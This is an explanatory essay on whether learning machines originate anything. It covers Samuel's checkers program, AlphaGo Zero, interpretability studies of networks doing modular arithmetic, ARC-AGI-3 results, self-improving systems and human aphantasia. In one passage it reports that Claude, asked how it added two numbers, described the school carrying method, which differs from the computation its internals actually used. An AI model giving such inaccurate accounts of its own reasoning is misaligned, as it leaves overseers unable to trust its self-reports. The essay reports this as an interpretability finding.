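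Samuel gave the program 38 features that he thought might be related to winning. He did not know how much each one mattered, or even whether some of them helped or hurt the side that had them. The program had to work this out by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha could change its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game.

Alpha had no teacher to tell it which moves were good, so Samuel had it check its own scores by looking ahead. He had noticed that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks, so a score from looking ahead is more trustworthy than one from the current board alone. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the board with a new score from looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour probably needed more weight, and those that had counted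 against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and reset the multipliers to match. It moved any feature that repeatedly ranked last to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost repeatedly, usually three times, the program set the most important multiplier to zero. Samuel needed this drastic step because a formula could get stuck when every small change made it worse, even though a much better formula existed.

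In the first test, all 16 multipliers started out equal. Alpha played extremely poorly for seven games. By the end of the 28-game test, people were describing the program as a better-than-average player, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one king in a double corner. At least 20 features had held the top place at some point, and two of them returned to it with their signs reversed, meaning that the program had switched from treating each as an advantage to treating it as a disadvantage, or the reverse. Samuel thought this learning was erratic and made changes that produced steadier progress in a second test.

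By 1964, the program consistently beat Samuel, according to Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). It also won a game against the Connecticut state champion, according to John McCarthy and Ed Feigenbaum's obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990). But Samuel wrote in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay checker masters.

A program can beat its author without learning if its search is fast enough. Samuel gave most of the credit to his machine's memory, accuracy and speed, and told Burck that it beat him by "detailed but unimaginative analysis". He also insisted that no machine would do anything until someone had shown it how to proceed, and denied that a machine could have a will of its own. But Samuel had not known how to write the formula that guided the search, and had instead shown the program how to look for a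 good one.

Samuel wrote the list of features himself, and said that nobody had found a satisfactory way for a program to invent its own. He also set the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed it, the program would have become steadily better at losing its pieces.

### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

Samuel mentioned another approach, in which a randomly connected network would learn through rewards and punishments. He thought it might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines but was still far from practical in 1959. DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks of roughly this kind, though it still relied partly on hand-designed features of the board.

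Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two networks, one that selected moves and another that predicted the winner. The system first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37, which had surprised the experts, came in the second game, and AlphaGo went on to win. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. A program that only imitated its human examples would almost never have played it. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but that this move had changed his mind. In the fourth game, he played an equally unlikely move and won.

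AlphaGo was trained on experts' games and used features that people had devised, so its skill could still be credited to those experts or designers. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained on no human games, and its only input was the stones on the board. It started with the rules of Go and a network with random weights, and at first it played at random.

For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used these to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually picked better moves than the network would have picked alone, so Silver and colleagues trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. They trained the network by gradient descent, partly to reduce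 the squared error between the predicted and actual results, as in the model with one weight.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human data and beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

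Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero found many of the corner sequences that professionals use on its own, and later came to prefer variations that had been unknown. It was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. That delay would be hard to explain if the researchers had been putting their own knowledge of Go into the program.

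### Decoding what a network has learned

None of this shows what a trained network's weights contain. Perhaps the network only stores a vast number of examples, like Millière and Rathkopf's imaginary model that had memorised a giant table of sums. Researchers have tested this by examining the inner workings of small networks, and the best-known case involves addition.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 made 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. At first the network behaved like a memorised table, soon getting every training pair right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through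 the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers worked out from the weights how it was doing this. It did not add numbers in the way children learn at school.

1. It turned each number into a position on a dial with 113 marks. On one dial, each unit was worth 14 marks, so 1 was at mark 14 and 2 was at mark 28. The network represented the position by the sine and cosine of its angle.
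2. It combined the two angles using formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gave the position of the sum on the dial.
3. It compared that position with the position of each of the 113 possible answers, and gave the closest match the highest score.

One dial would not be reliable, because an answer that is wrong by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 marks away, one mark short of a full turn, and so looks almost right. The network therefore used five dials, on which a unit was worth 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. On the second dial, the same wrong answer is 54 marks from the right one, almost on the opposite side. The network added up the scores from all five dials, and only the correct answer scored well on every one.

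To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's calculation. Removing the five dials left the network doing no better than chance, while removing everything else of that type made it do slightly better than before. This is good evidence that the network used the method and that the researchers had not just found a pattern they liked.

Mathematicians have known these formulas for centuries, but nobody had put trigonometry into the network. One of the researchers' settings kept pushing the network's weights towards zero, and without some pressure of this kind the network never got beyond memorising. But that setting is a single number unrelated to trigonometry.

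Researchers have since found similar methods elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that learned to do clock addition with pictures of numbers, using the same trigonometry. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment with multiplication instead of addition. Earlier researchers had looked for a simple method in networks that multiply but hadn't found one. Nguyen showed that this was because they had listed the numbers in an unhelpful order.

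The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. This is easiest to see on a clock with seven hours, where the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth (two plus three), which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. Powers of 3 also produce every number except 0 on a 113-hour clock. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by which power of 3 each one is, 496 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer followed a simple repeating pattern, whereas none did when the numbers were in their usual order.

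Nguyen then trained more networks on the same task with different random starting weights. About 80 percent of them learned this method, and they varied in which dials they used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had changed the settings for clock addition and got networks that worked in qualitatively different ways. So programmers can influence the method through their settings, but they do not choose it, and they may not know what it is until somebody examines how the network works.

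Each of these networks does only one small task. Language models are much harder to study, but researchers have decoded parts of some of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, receives text as a list of code numbers, which don't directly show how much room is left on a line. But when the text has lines of a fixed width, the model learns to break them in the right places, usually by the third line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that it counts the characters since the last break, compares the count with the line width, and checks whether the next word will fit. In one example with 50-character lines, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. The model represents the count as a position along a twisting curve, and when the researchers altered this position, the model changed where it broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*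 (2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B.

Claude also adds in a way that nobody taught it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimates the answer roughly while another works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. Anthropic also says its tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even for a short prompt, so there may be more to the method.

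### Is it still derivative?

Some critics deny that machines learn. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, in Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, compares a learning program to the baseball glove he had as a boy. He argues that the glove took on the shape of his hand and the ball with use but learned nothing, because only creatures with minds can acquire knowledge. Anyone who uses "learn" this way can call training "adjustment", but the programmer still did not write its result. The glove is also a poor comparison for Nanda and colleagues' network, which correctly answered thousands of sums that had played no part in shaping it.

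Fung accepts that machines can appear to learn, but argues that anything original in the result is an extension of human design, because people supply the data, the training process and the standard of success. ChatGPT, for example, depends on text people wrote and training they designed.

People do not always supply the data a machine learns from. ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it is reasonable to suspect that some of what looks original in its output comes from there. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned from games it generated itself. But people supplied the goal in every one of these cases, and training does not remove the dependence on a goal. Samuel's program would have learned to lose if he had set that as its goal.

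But much the same is true of a taught child. Parents and teachers choose what a child reads and practises, and they decide what earns praise. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that children pick up the meanings of words and the rules of grammar from the language around them, not from dictionaries and grammar books. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and argued that a person's genes are a program too, and that his talents then depend on how he absorbs and uses what life provides. Fung's argument is in difficulty even without that claim, because if learning from material that other people chose ruled out originality, no educated person could originate anything.

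Fung anticipates this reply and answers that children can change their goals and interests in ways nobody else determined, whereas people decide what counts as a better answer from ChatGPT. This difference may well be important, and how much of a trained system stays fixed is a separate question. But Lovelace's objection was about what a machine can do once it has a goal, not who chooses the goal. An engineer's bridge design may still be original even though the engineer did not choose the river, the budget or the need for a bridge.

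The people who build and train a model deserve some credit for what it achieves, as teachers do for what their pupils achieve, and probably more than most teachers. Samuel deserves a great deal, since he wrote the program, listed the features and defined winning. But he could not have specified how much each feature was worth, because he did not know.

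## What stays fixed in a system that learns

Training changes a model's weights but usually not the chip, the sequence of arithmetic operations or the rule that adjusts the weights. The weights normally stop changing too when a developer releases the model. So someone can accept that no programmer wrote the weights and still argue that the fixed parts will always limit what a learning machine can do. Whether this is right depends on what each of those parts prevents the machine from doing.

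| Layer | Who sets it | Can it change? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions | Chip designers | Hardly at all once the chip exists | Speed, and problems that no computer can solve |
| Architecture (the recipe for the arithmetic) | Engineers | Usually only when they train a new model | How much text the model can take in at once, and how much it calculates per word |
| Training objective | Developers | Between stages of training | What training makes the model better at |
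| Data | Developers choose it, and people or machines produce it | Until training ends | What the model has a chance to learn |
| Update rule | Engineers, with a few recent exceptions | Rarely during training | How fast and how reliably training finds good weights |
| Weights after release | The training program | When the developer trains a new version | What the model can do without help from its input |

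Of the things that stay fixed, the processor probably limits a learning system the least. As Turing pointed out, a machine with a few simple instructions can imitate any other digital machine if it has enough memory and time. Some problems are beyond every program, such as determining for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. But nobody knows a method by which people could solve those problems either.

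A system's architecture restricts what it can do. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so it may fail at a problem that needs more. Models can partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input. The training objective restricts what a system learns most directly, because it defines what counts as improvement.

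People have fixed layers too. Nobody chooses the chemistry that strengthens or weakens connections between brain cells, or how few unrelated things they can keep in mind at once. But those connections keep changing throughout life, whereas the weights of current models usually don't change after release.

### Adapting with frozen weights

A model with frozen weights can still pick up a new rule during a conversation. If someone types "2 gives 6, 5 gives 15, what does 4 give?", a chatbot will answer 12. The one-weight model in the previous section needed several rounds of training to get close to multiplying by 3, but the chatbot's weights don't change. The chatbot works out the multiplier from the examples, and the 3 exists only in the intermediate results of that calculation. If the examples had been "2 gives 10, 5 gives 25", the same weights would have produced 20.

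Engineers call this in-context learning. Changing either a model's weights or its input can change what it does. A pocket calculator also gives different answers to different inputs, but it cannot follow a new rule that its user types in. Language models can, probably because the beginning of a text often contains patterns that help to predict the rest, so training favoured weights that detect them. Claude 3.5 Haiku detected such a pattern when it worked out the width of a text's lines from the first few.

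A rule that a chatbot picks up in one conversation is gone in the next. Many chatbots save notes and insert them into later conversations. This differs from lasting learning, though it can look similar, because the notes take up room in the input and the model has to process them again each time, whereas a person who has learned Spanish can speak it without rereading the grammar book.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

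ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games released in March 2026, tests how well a system adapts to unfamiliar rules. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and relied only on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

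Members of the public solved every game, but in March no leading model scored even 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the errors of two models released soon afterwards. In one game, the player has to turn a container of paint and then dip it to copy a picture in the corner. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out the purpose of either action. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

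The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and thinking between actions is free. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a machine that needed 20 would score 0.25, and one that needed 100 would score 0.01. A very low score can mean that a machine solved the level but used far more actions than the person did, though models also failed outright, as in the paint game.

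Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test setup and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) lists its score in the standard setup as 70.3 percent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 percent.

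Between requests, the model in the standard setup keeps only the notes it has written. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. A person playing under the standard conditions would lose their train of thought after every move and have to continue from their notes.

A score of 100 percent means that the model matched or beat the human standard on every level, because each level's score is capped at 1 and a good level can't make up for a bad one. A score of 70.3 percent is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by finishing every level with about 19 percent more actions than the human standard, or by playing most levels perfectly and failing the rest.

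ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember their earlier moves. It also contains no information about the games, which matters because hand-built aids can inflate a score. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had written for a game they knew, scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

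In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. The 99.9 percent run was much more expensive than human players, at about $19,000. People in the study received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so at those rates one person could have played all 135 games for less than $3,000.

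Models may have had relevant practice. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, when solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used that test's number code for colours, which nobody had mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. Developers could also have trained later models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But the games behind these scores were not public, and the designers tried to make each one different. Practice would therefore mostly have taught a model how to explore an unfamiliar game, and many of the human players had presumably practised that too.

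The ARC Prize results show that a system with frozen weights can deal with rules it did not encounter in training. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra can learn anything a person can. The games are predictable and have definite goals, unlike much of life.

### Making the fixed parts learn

Researchers have also tried to make some of the fixed layers adjustable. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes material for its own further training.

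1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights using that list.
3. The model answers questions about the passage without being able to look at it.
4. The researchers train the model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

Before training, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 percent. Training it on lists written by the untrained model raised the score to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of practice at writing the lists, the score reached 47.0 percent, slightly higher than with lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

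In a second experiment, a small model tried eight visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series. It solved none of them when it only had the worked examples in its input. SEAL then let it choose how to train itself on those examples. Its attempts succeeded 20 percent of the time before it had practised making such choices and 72.5 percent of the time afterwards. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew a model of this size could solve with the right training, so the result shows that the model learned to choose its training well, not that it could solve such puzzles in general.

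SEAL's changes last after the conversation ends, but as Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason developers don't let a released model learn from every conversation. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out another limit. SEAL's model chooses training material and some settings, but a fixed procedure still turns them into new weights.

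*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the weights of its language model stay frozen. The agent consists of the model and tools for reading, changing and running code. It studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its program. The researchers then test the new version and add it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Any version in the archive can be the next to modify itself, so an unpromising one may turn out to be useful later.

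After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a test of programming tasks in existing projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Agents did worse when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving themselves. But people had written the procedure that ran the archive, and the agents could not change it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

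Even the update rule can be learned. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh and colleagues had a program search for a rule for learning from rewards. The search used only toy problems, but agents using the rule also learned to play Atari games reasonably well. DiscoRL, a 2025 successor, did considerably better. Its rule matched or beat the best-known rules written by people on Atari games and two other sets of games, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

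DiscoRL's update rule is itself a network. It determines how other networks change as they learn to play games, and training adjusts its weights so that those networks end up with higher scores. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeated the procedure on a smaller scale, reports that training one version of DiscoRL's rule took about 34.2 billion steps across 57 games. People still chose the games and wrote the rule used to adjust the update network's weights.

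All these systems have a part that stays fixed, as Turing expected when he compared a learning machine's permanent rules to the US Constitution. Each layer that learns needs another layer to change it, and the last layer is the processor, which stays fixed. This does not show that the system's abilities have a ceiling, because the processor does not determine which update rule a search will find.

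### No free lunch

Some people cite the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no machine could learn everything. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Under the learning version, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average in cases they have not seen.

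Suppose four cards lie face down, and each is either red or blue. You turn over three, and all are red. One learner predicts that the fourth is red because the others were, and another predicts blue for the same reason. Of the 16 possible arrangements of colours, only two begin with three reds, one ending in red and the other in blue. If all 16 are equally likely, both learners have an even chance of being right, although the first prediction looks more sensible.

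Learning from experience works only if the learner's assumptions suit the world, for instance that things which have occurred together will continue to do so. A learner cannot get its first assumptions from experience, so every learner has to start with some built in.

The theorem applies to any learner, including a human one, so it does not give people an advantage. It also allows one learner to be better than another at every task anyone cares about. Most of the problems it averages over are patternless, like predicting coin tosses, and no learner can do well at those. Real tasks such as translation and medical diagnosis are full of patterns, so one learner can do much better than another at all of them and do worse only on problems that never come up.

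### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 to argue that machines have a limit that people do not. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence called G that amounts to "This system cannot prove G." If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove G, which means G is true.

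Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine.
2. Then some formal system produces exactly what the mathematician can prove.
3. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own G.
4. But the mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician is not that machine, and the same argument works for any other machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

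The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made early on, is that step 4 claims too much. Gödel's proof shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can normally prove this conditional as well. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. Nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to describe a whole mathematician, and experts have been wrong about much simpler ones. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction.

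Step 2 is doubtful for people and for today's models. Both make mistakes and change their answers, so neither produces only the theorems of one consistent system. A language model can write down G for a textbook system and explain why it is true, as a lecturer would.

Turing had considered the mathematical objection in 1950, before Lucas wrote. He granted that any particular machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. He added that a person who outdid one machine on one question would not have outdone all machines, since another machine might answer it. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a human counterpart to G: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it.

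People still produce new versions of the argument. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that a language model could never originate a theorem about its own limits, though it could understand one that came from outside. The draft wrongly assumes that a computer can always decide what a system can derive if the system has finitely many rules. Finitely many rules can generate endless derivations, just as a four-line program could search forever for another number like 81.

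Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would give little support to premise 5. It would mean that, for every machine, there is at least one sentence that a person could prove and the machine could not. That machine might still be better than any mathematician at the problems mathematicians actually work on.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a different argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), based on affordances, the things that an object or situation allows a creature to do. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or prop up a window. Nobody could list all its uses, or deduce from its use on screws that it can open a tin. They argue that a program can only recombine symbols and operations that somebody specified before it started, so it can never discover a use that lies outside them, whereas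 living things do this all the time.

This is a good objection to a robot that chooses from a stored list of uses, but a fixed set of symbols doesn't limit a system to a fixed list of uses. With the 26 letters of English, people can describe any number of uses that nobody has thought of yet, and so can a language model. Improvising well also only requires finding a use that works when it is needed, not listing every use in advance.

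Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that when a chatbot suggests propping up a window with a screwdriver, it relies on what people have written about such things. That is often true, but it is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, which invented its own shorthand for the moving parts of unfamiliar games. When ARC Prize separately tested it with tools for running code, it wrote special programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding the way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. Still, the maze allowed only a few kinds of action, so it isn't the open-ended world that Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman had in mind.

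The argument is strongest for a machine whose sensors cannot detect the property that would make an object useful. But human senses are fixed too. We cannot see ultraviolet light, yet people found uses for it by building instruments that turned it into something they could see. A machine that can use instruments may also be able to detect what its own sensors miss.

### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers cannot reproduce human intelligence because they can only run mathematical models, and no such model can capture human minds and societies well enough. These are complex systems that depend on their history and keep changing in ways that past examples do not reveal, so no sample of their behaviour represents what they will do next. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that machines do very well in closed settings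 such as board games, but thought that no machine would master open-ended conversation.

Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though a defender of the book could say that they still do not converse exactly as people do. Even if that is so, a machine can outperform a human mind without reproducing it, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess.

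Complexity also makes prediction hard for everybody. An election depends on millions of people who influence one another, so nobody can calculate the result exactly. A machine only needs to make smaller errors than human forecasters to outperform them, and Astral Codex Ten reported that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on questions like that. Human forecasters also learn from a limited sample of the past, using brains they did not design.

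Landgrebe and Smith are right that a model trained on the past can fail when the world changes. Frozen weights make this worse. If a government falls the day after training ends, the model will keep naming the old prime minister until the news appears in its input or a developer retrains it.

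## What imagination is, and whether machines have any

According to Premise 2 of the popular argument, a computer cannot imagine or originate anything. In the search for 81, a program produced a result nobody foresaw, but few people would say that it imagined anything. Whether a computer can imagine depends on what "imagine" means, and even specialists find the word hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), the philosopher Kendall Walton went through many examples of imagining, asked whether he should now spell out what they have in common, and answered, "Yes, if we can. But I can't."

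People use the word "imagination" for at least four things. One is a felt mental image, which is like seeing or hearing something that isn't there, such as when someone pictures their front door or has a song stuck in their head.

Imagination can also mean supposing something for the sake of argument and working out what would follow. Two friends at a party might ask how they would get home if the last train were cancelled, and neither has to picture a train to answer.

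People also simulate what would happen if they did something. Someone who wonders whether an old couch will fit in a new flat can imagine standing it on end and trying to get it round the bend in the stairs. This is useful only if the imagined couch keeps its real size and doesn't pass through walls.

Finally, "imagination" can mean coming up with new ideas, as a parent does when making up a bedtime story. Psychologists study this as creativity, and whether machines can do it is a separate question.

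These often occur together, but not always. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* can imagine that elves live forever, but doesn't have time to picture an endless life. Someone picturing a suitcase in the living room can also imagine a cat hidden behind it without the picture changing. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all thought that imagination must involve images. Philosophers now tend to accept that people can imagine without images, although some, such as Amy Kind, disagree.

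Computers have been supposing things since the first chess programs. Such a program tries a move on a copy of the board, works out the possible replies, and then discards the copy, leaving the real board unchanged. People also keep what they imagine separate from what they believe, which the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls quarantining. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party saw someone tip over one of several empty cups. They then treated that cup as empty and the others as full. A child at such a party still doesn't expect the real table to be wet.

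### People without mental images

If good performance needs felt images, people without them should perform badly. Aphantasia is the absence or near-absence of voluntary mental images. People with aphantasia know what their kitchen looks like but see little or nothing when they think about it. *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) puts the prevalence of aphantasia at about 3 to 5 percent, though only about 0.7 percent of people report no visual imagery at all.

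Physical measurements suggest that people with aphantasia have different experiences from everyone else, rather than just describing the same experiences differently. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright light, and they sweat slightly when they read a frightening story. Phillips notes in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that people with aphantasia show neither response.

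Psychologists have long used mental rotation to study imagery. In the classic experiment, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination*, people compared pairs of figures, one of which was rotated. The greater the rotation, the longer people took to answer, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave two mental rotation tests to a large group of people with aphantasia. This group answered more slowly than people with ordinary imagery but made fewer mistakes. Most people in the comparison group imagined turning the object or themselves, while people with aphantasia tended to compare features using logical rules. Both groups took longer over larger rotations, so taking longer doesn't prove that someone is turning a mental picture.

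*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a man known as MX who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face. On a rotation test, he was as accurate as ten people of similar age and occupation, but slower. He said he compared the angles between the objects. His answers took about the same time for all rotations between 40 degrees and nearly a half-turn.

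In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree asked 48 people with aphantasia and 95 without it to compare things that weren't present, such as whether a train or a car is louder. Those with aphantasia were again generally slower but more accurate. About 40 percent of them had a postgraduate education, compared with 18 percent of the others, which may partly explain their greater accuracy.

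The results for visual memory are less clear. In *Mental Imagery abilities affect visual working memory performance*, people had to remember coloured squares, intricate patterns or words for a short time, and those with aphantasia did significantly worse in both experiments. But *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia* found minimal differences between 45 people with aphantasia and 51 without on reasoning and working-memory tasks. Monzel and colleagues describe the differences across studies as small and inconsistent, and suggest that they may appear only when a task is too hard for other strategies to make up for the missing images. That would fit *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, in which one person with aphantasia matched everyone else on a memory task until it required great precision.

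Consciously experienced mental images seem to help most with detail. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* (Milton et al., 2021) compared 24 people with aphantasia, 25 with extremely vivid imagery and 20 in between. Those with aphantasia gave fewer details when they described their past or imagined a future event. Eyewitnesses with aphantasia also report less, but their reports are no less accurate.

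Some artists have no mental images, a condition called aphantasia. *Plural Imagination* (MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues, 2022) compared how artists with and without imagery work. Blomkvist's *Imagination, Creativity, and Aphantasia* notes that 12 of them had aphantasia. One artist with imagery spent days or months composing a whole piece in the mind before starting on paper, while one without it often started a picture with no goal and let it develop on the page. At an exhibition of such work, nobody could tell from the pieces which artists had aphantasia and which had unusually vivid imagery, according to the University of Glasgow's Centre for the Study of Perceptual Experience. Scientific American's *Does Not Being Able to Picture Something in Your Mind* gives another example of an artist without mental images, Glen Keane, who animated characters for *The Little Mermaid*.

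The success of a few artists with aphantasia shows that people can make art without mental images, but not that images make no difference. In an earlier survey that Milton and colleagues cite, people with aphantasia were more likely to work in science or mathematics, while those with extremely vivid imagery more often had creative jobs.

Mental rotation, then, can be done well without felt visual images. Two explanations of why people with aphantasia do so well could limit what this shows. Phillips thinks many of them lack images of colours and surfaces but keep spatial imagery, a sense of where things are and how they are arranged, which is all rotation requires. Alternatively, they may have images they don't experience. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* describes a study of 14 people with aphantasia and 18 without, in which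 brain scans showed traces of what they were trying to picture, even in those who saw nothing.

If the second explanation is right, mental rotation may need the brain processes behind imagery, but it still does not need the conscious experience of it. However, people with aphantasia are conscious and have spent their lives looking at and handling things, so their success cannot show that a system with no experience at all could do the same. Researchers have to test machines to find that out.

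### Imagery puzzles for language models

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models a kind of puzzle that psychologists had thought people could solve only with mental pictures. One of them goes like this:

1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Turn it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the middle of the bottom.

The result looks like an umbrella. The researchers used 12 puzzles from a 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones, whose answers the models could not have read anywhere. A hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and solved them without drawing. Other people and the researchers then rated how well each answer described the final shape, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

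| Solver | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |

The top three models clearly beat people. The researchers say o3 did too, but its lead falls short of the stricter standard they set to account for making many comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 was roughly level with people, and most of the other models did worse.

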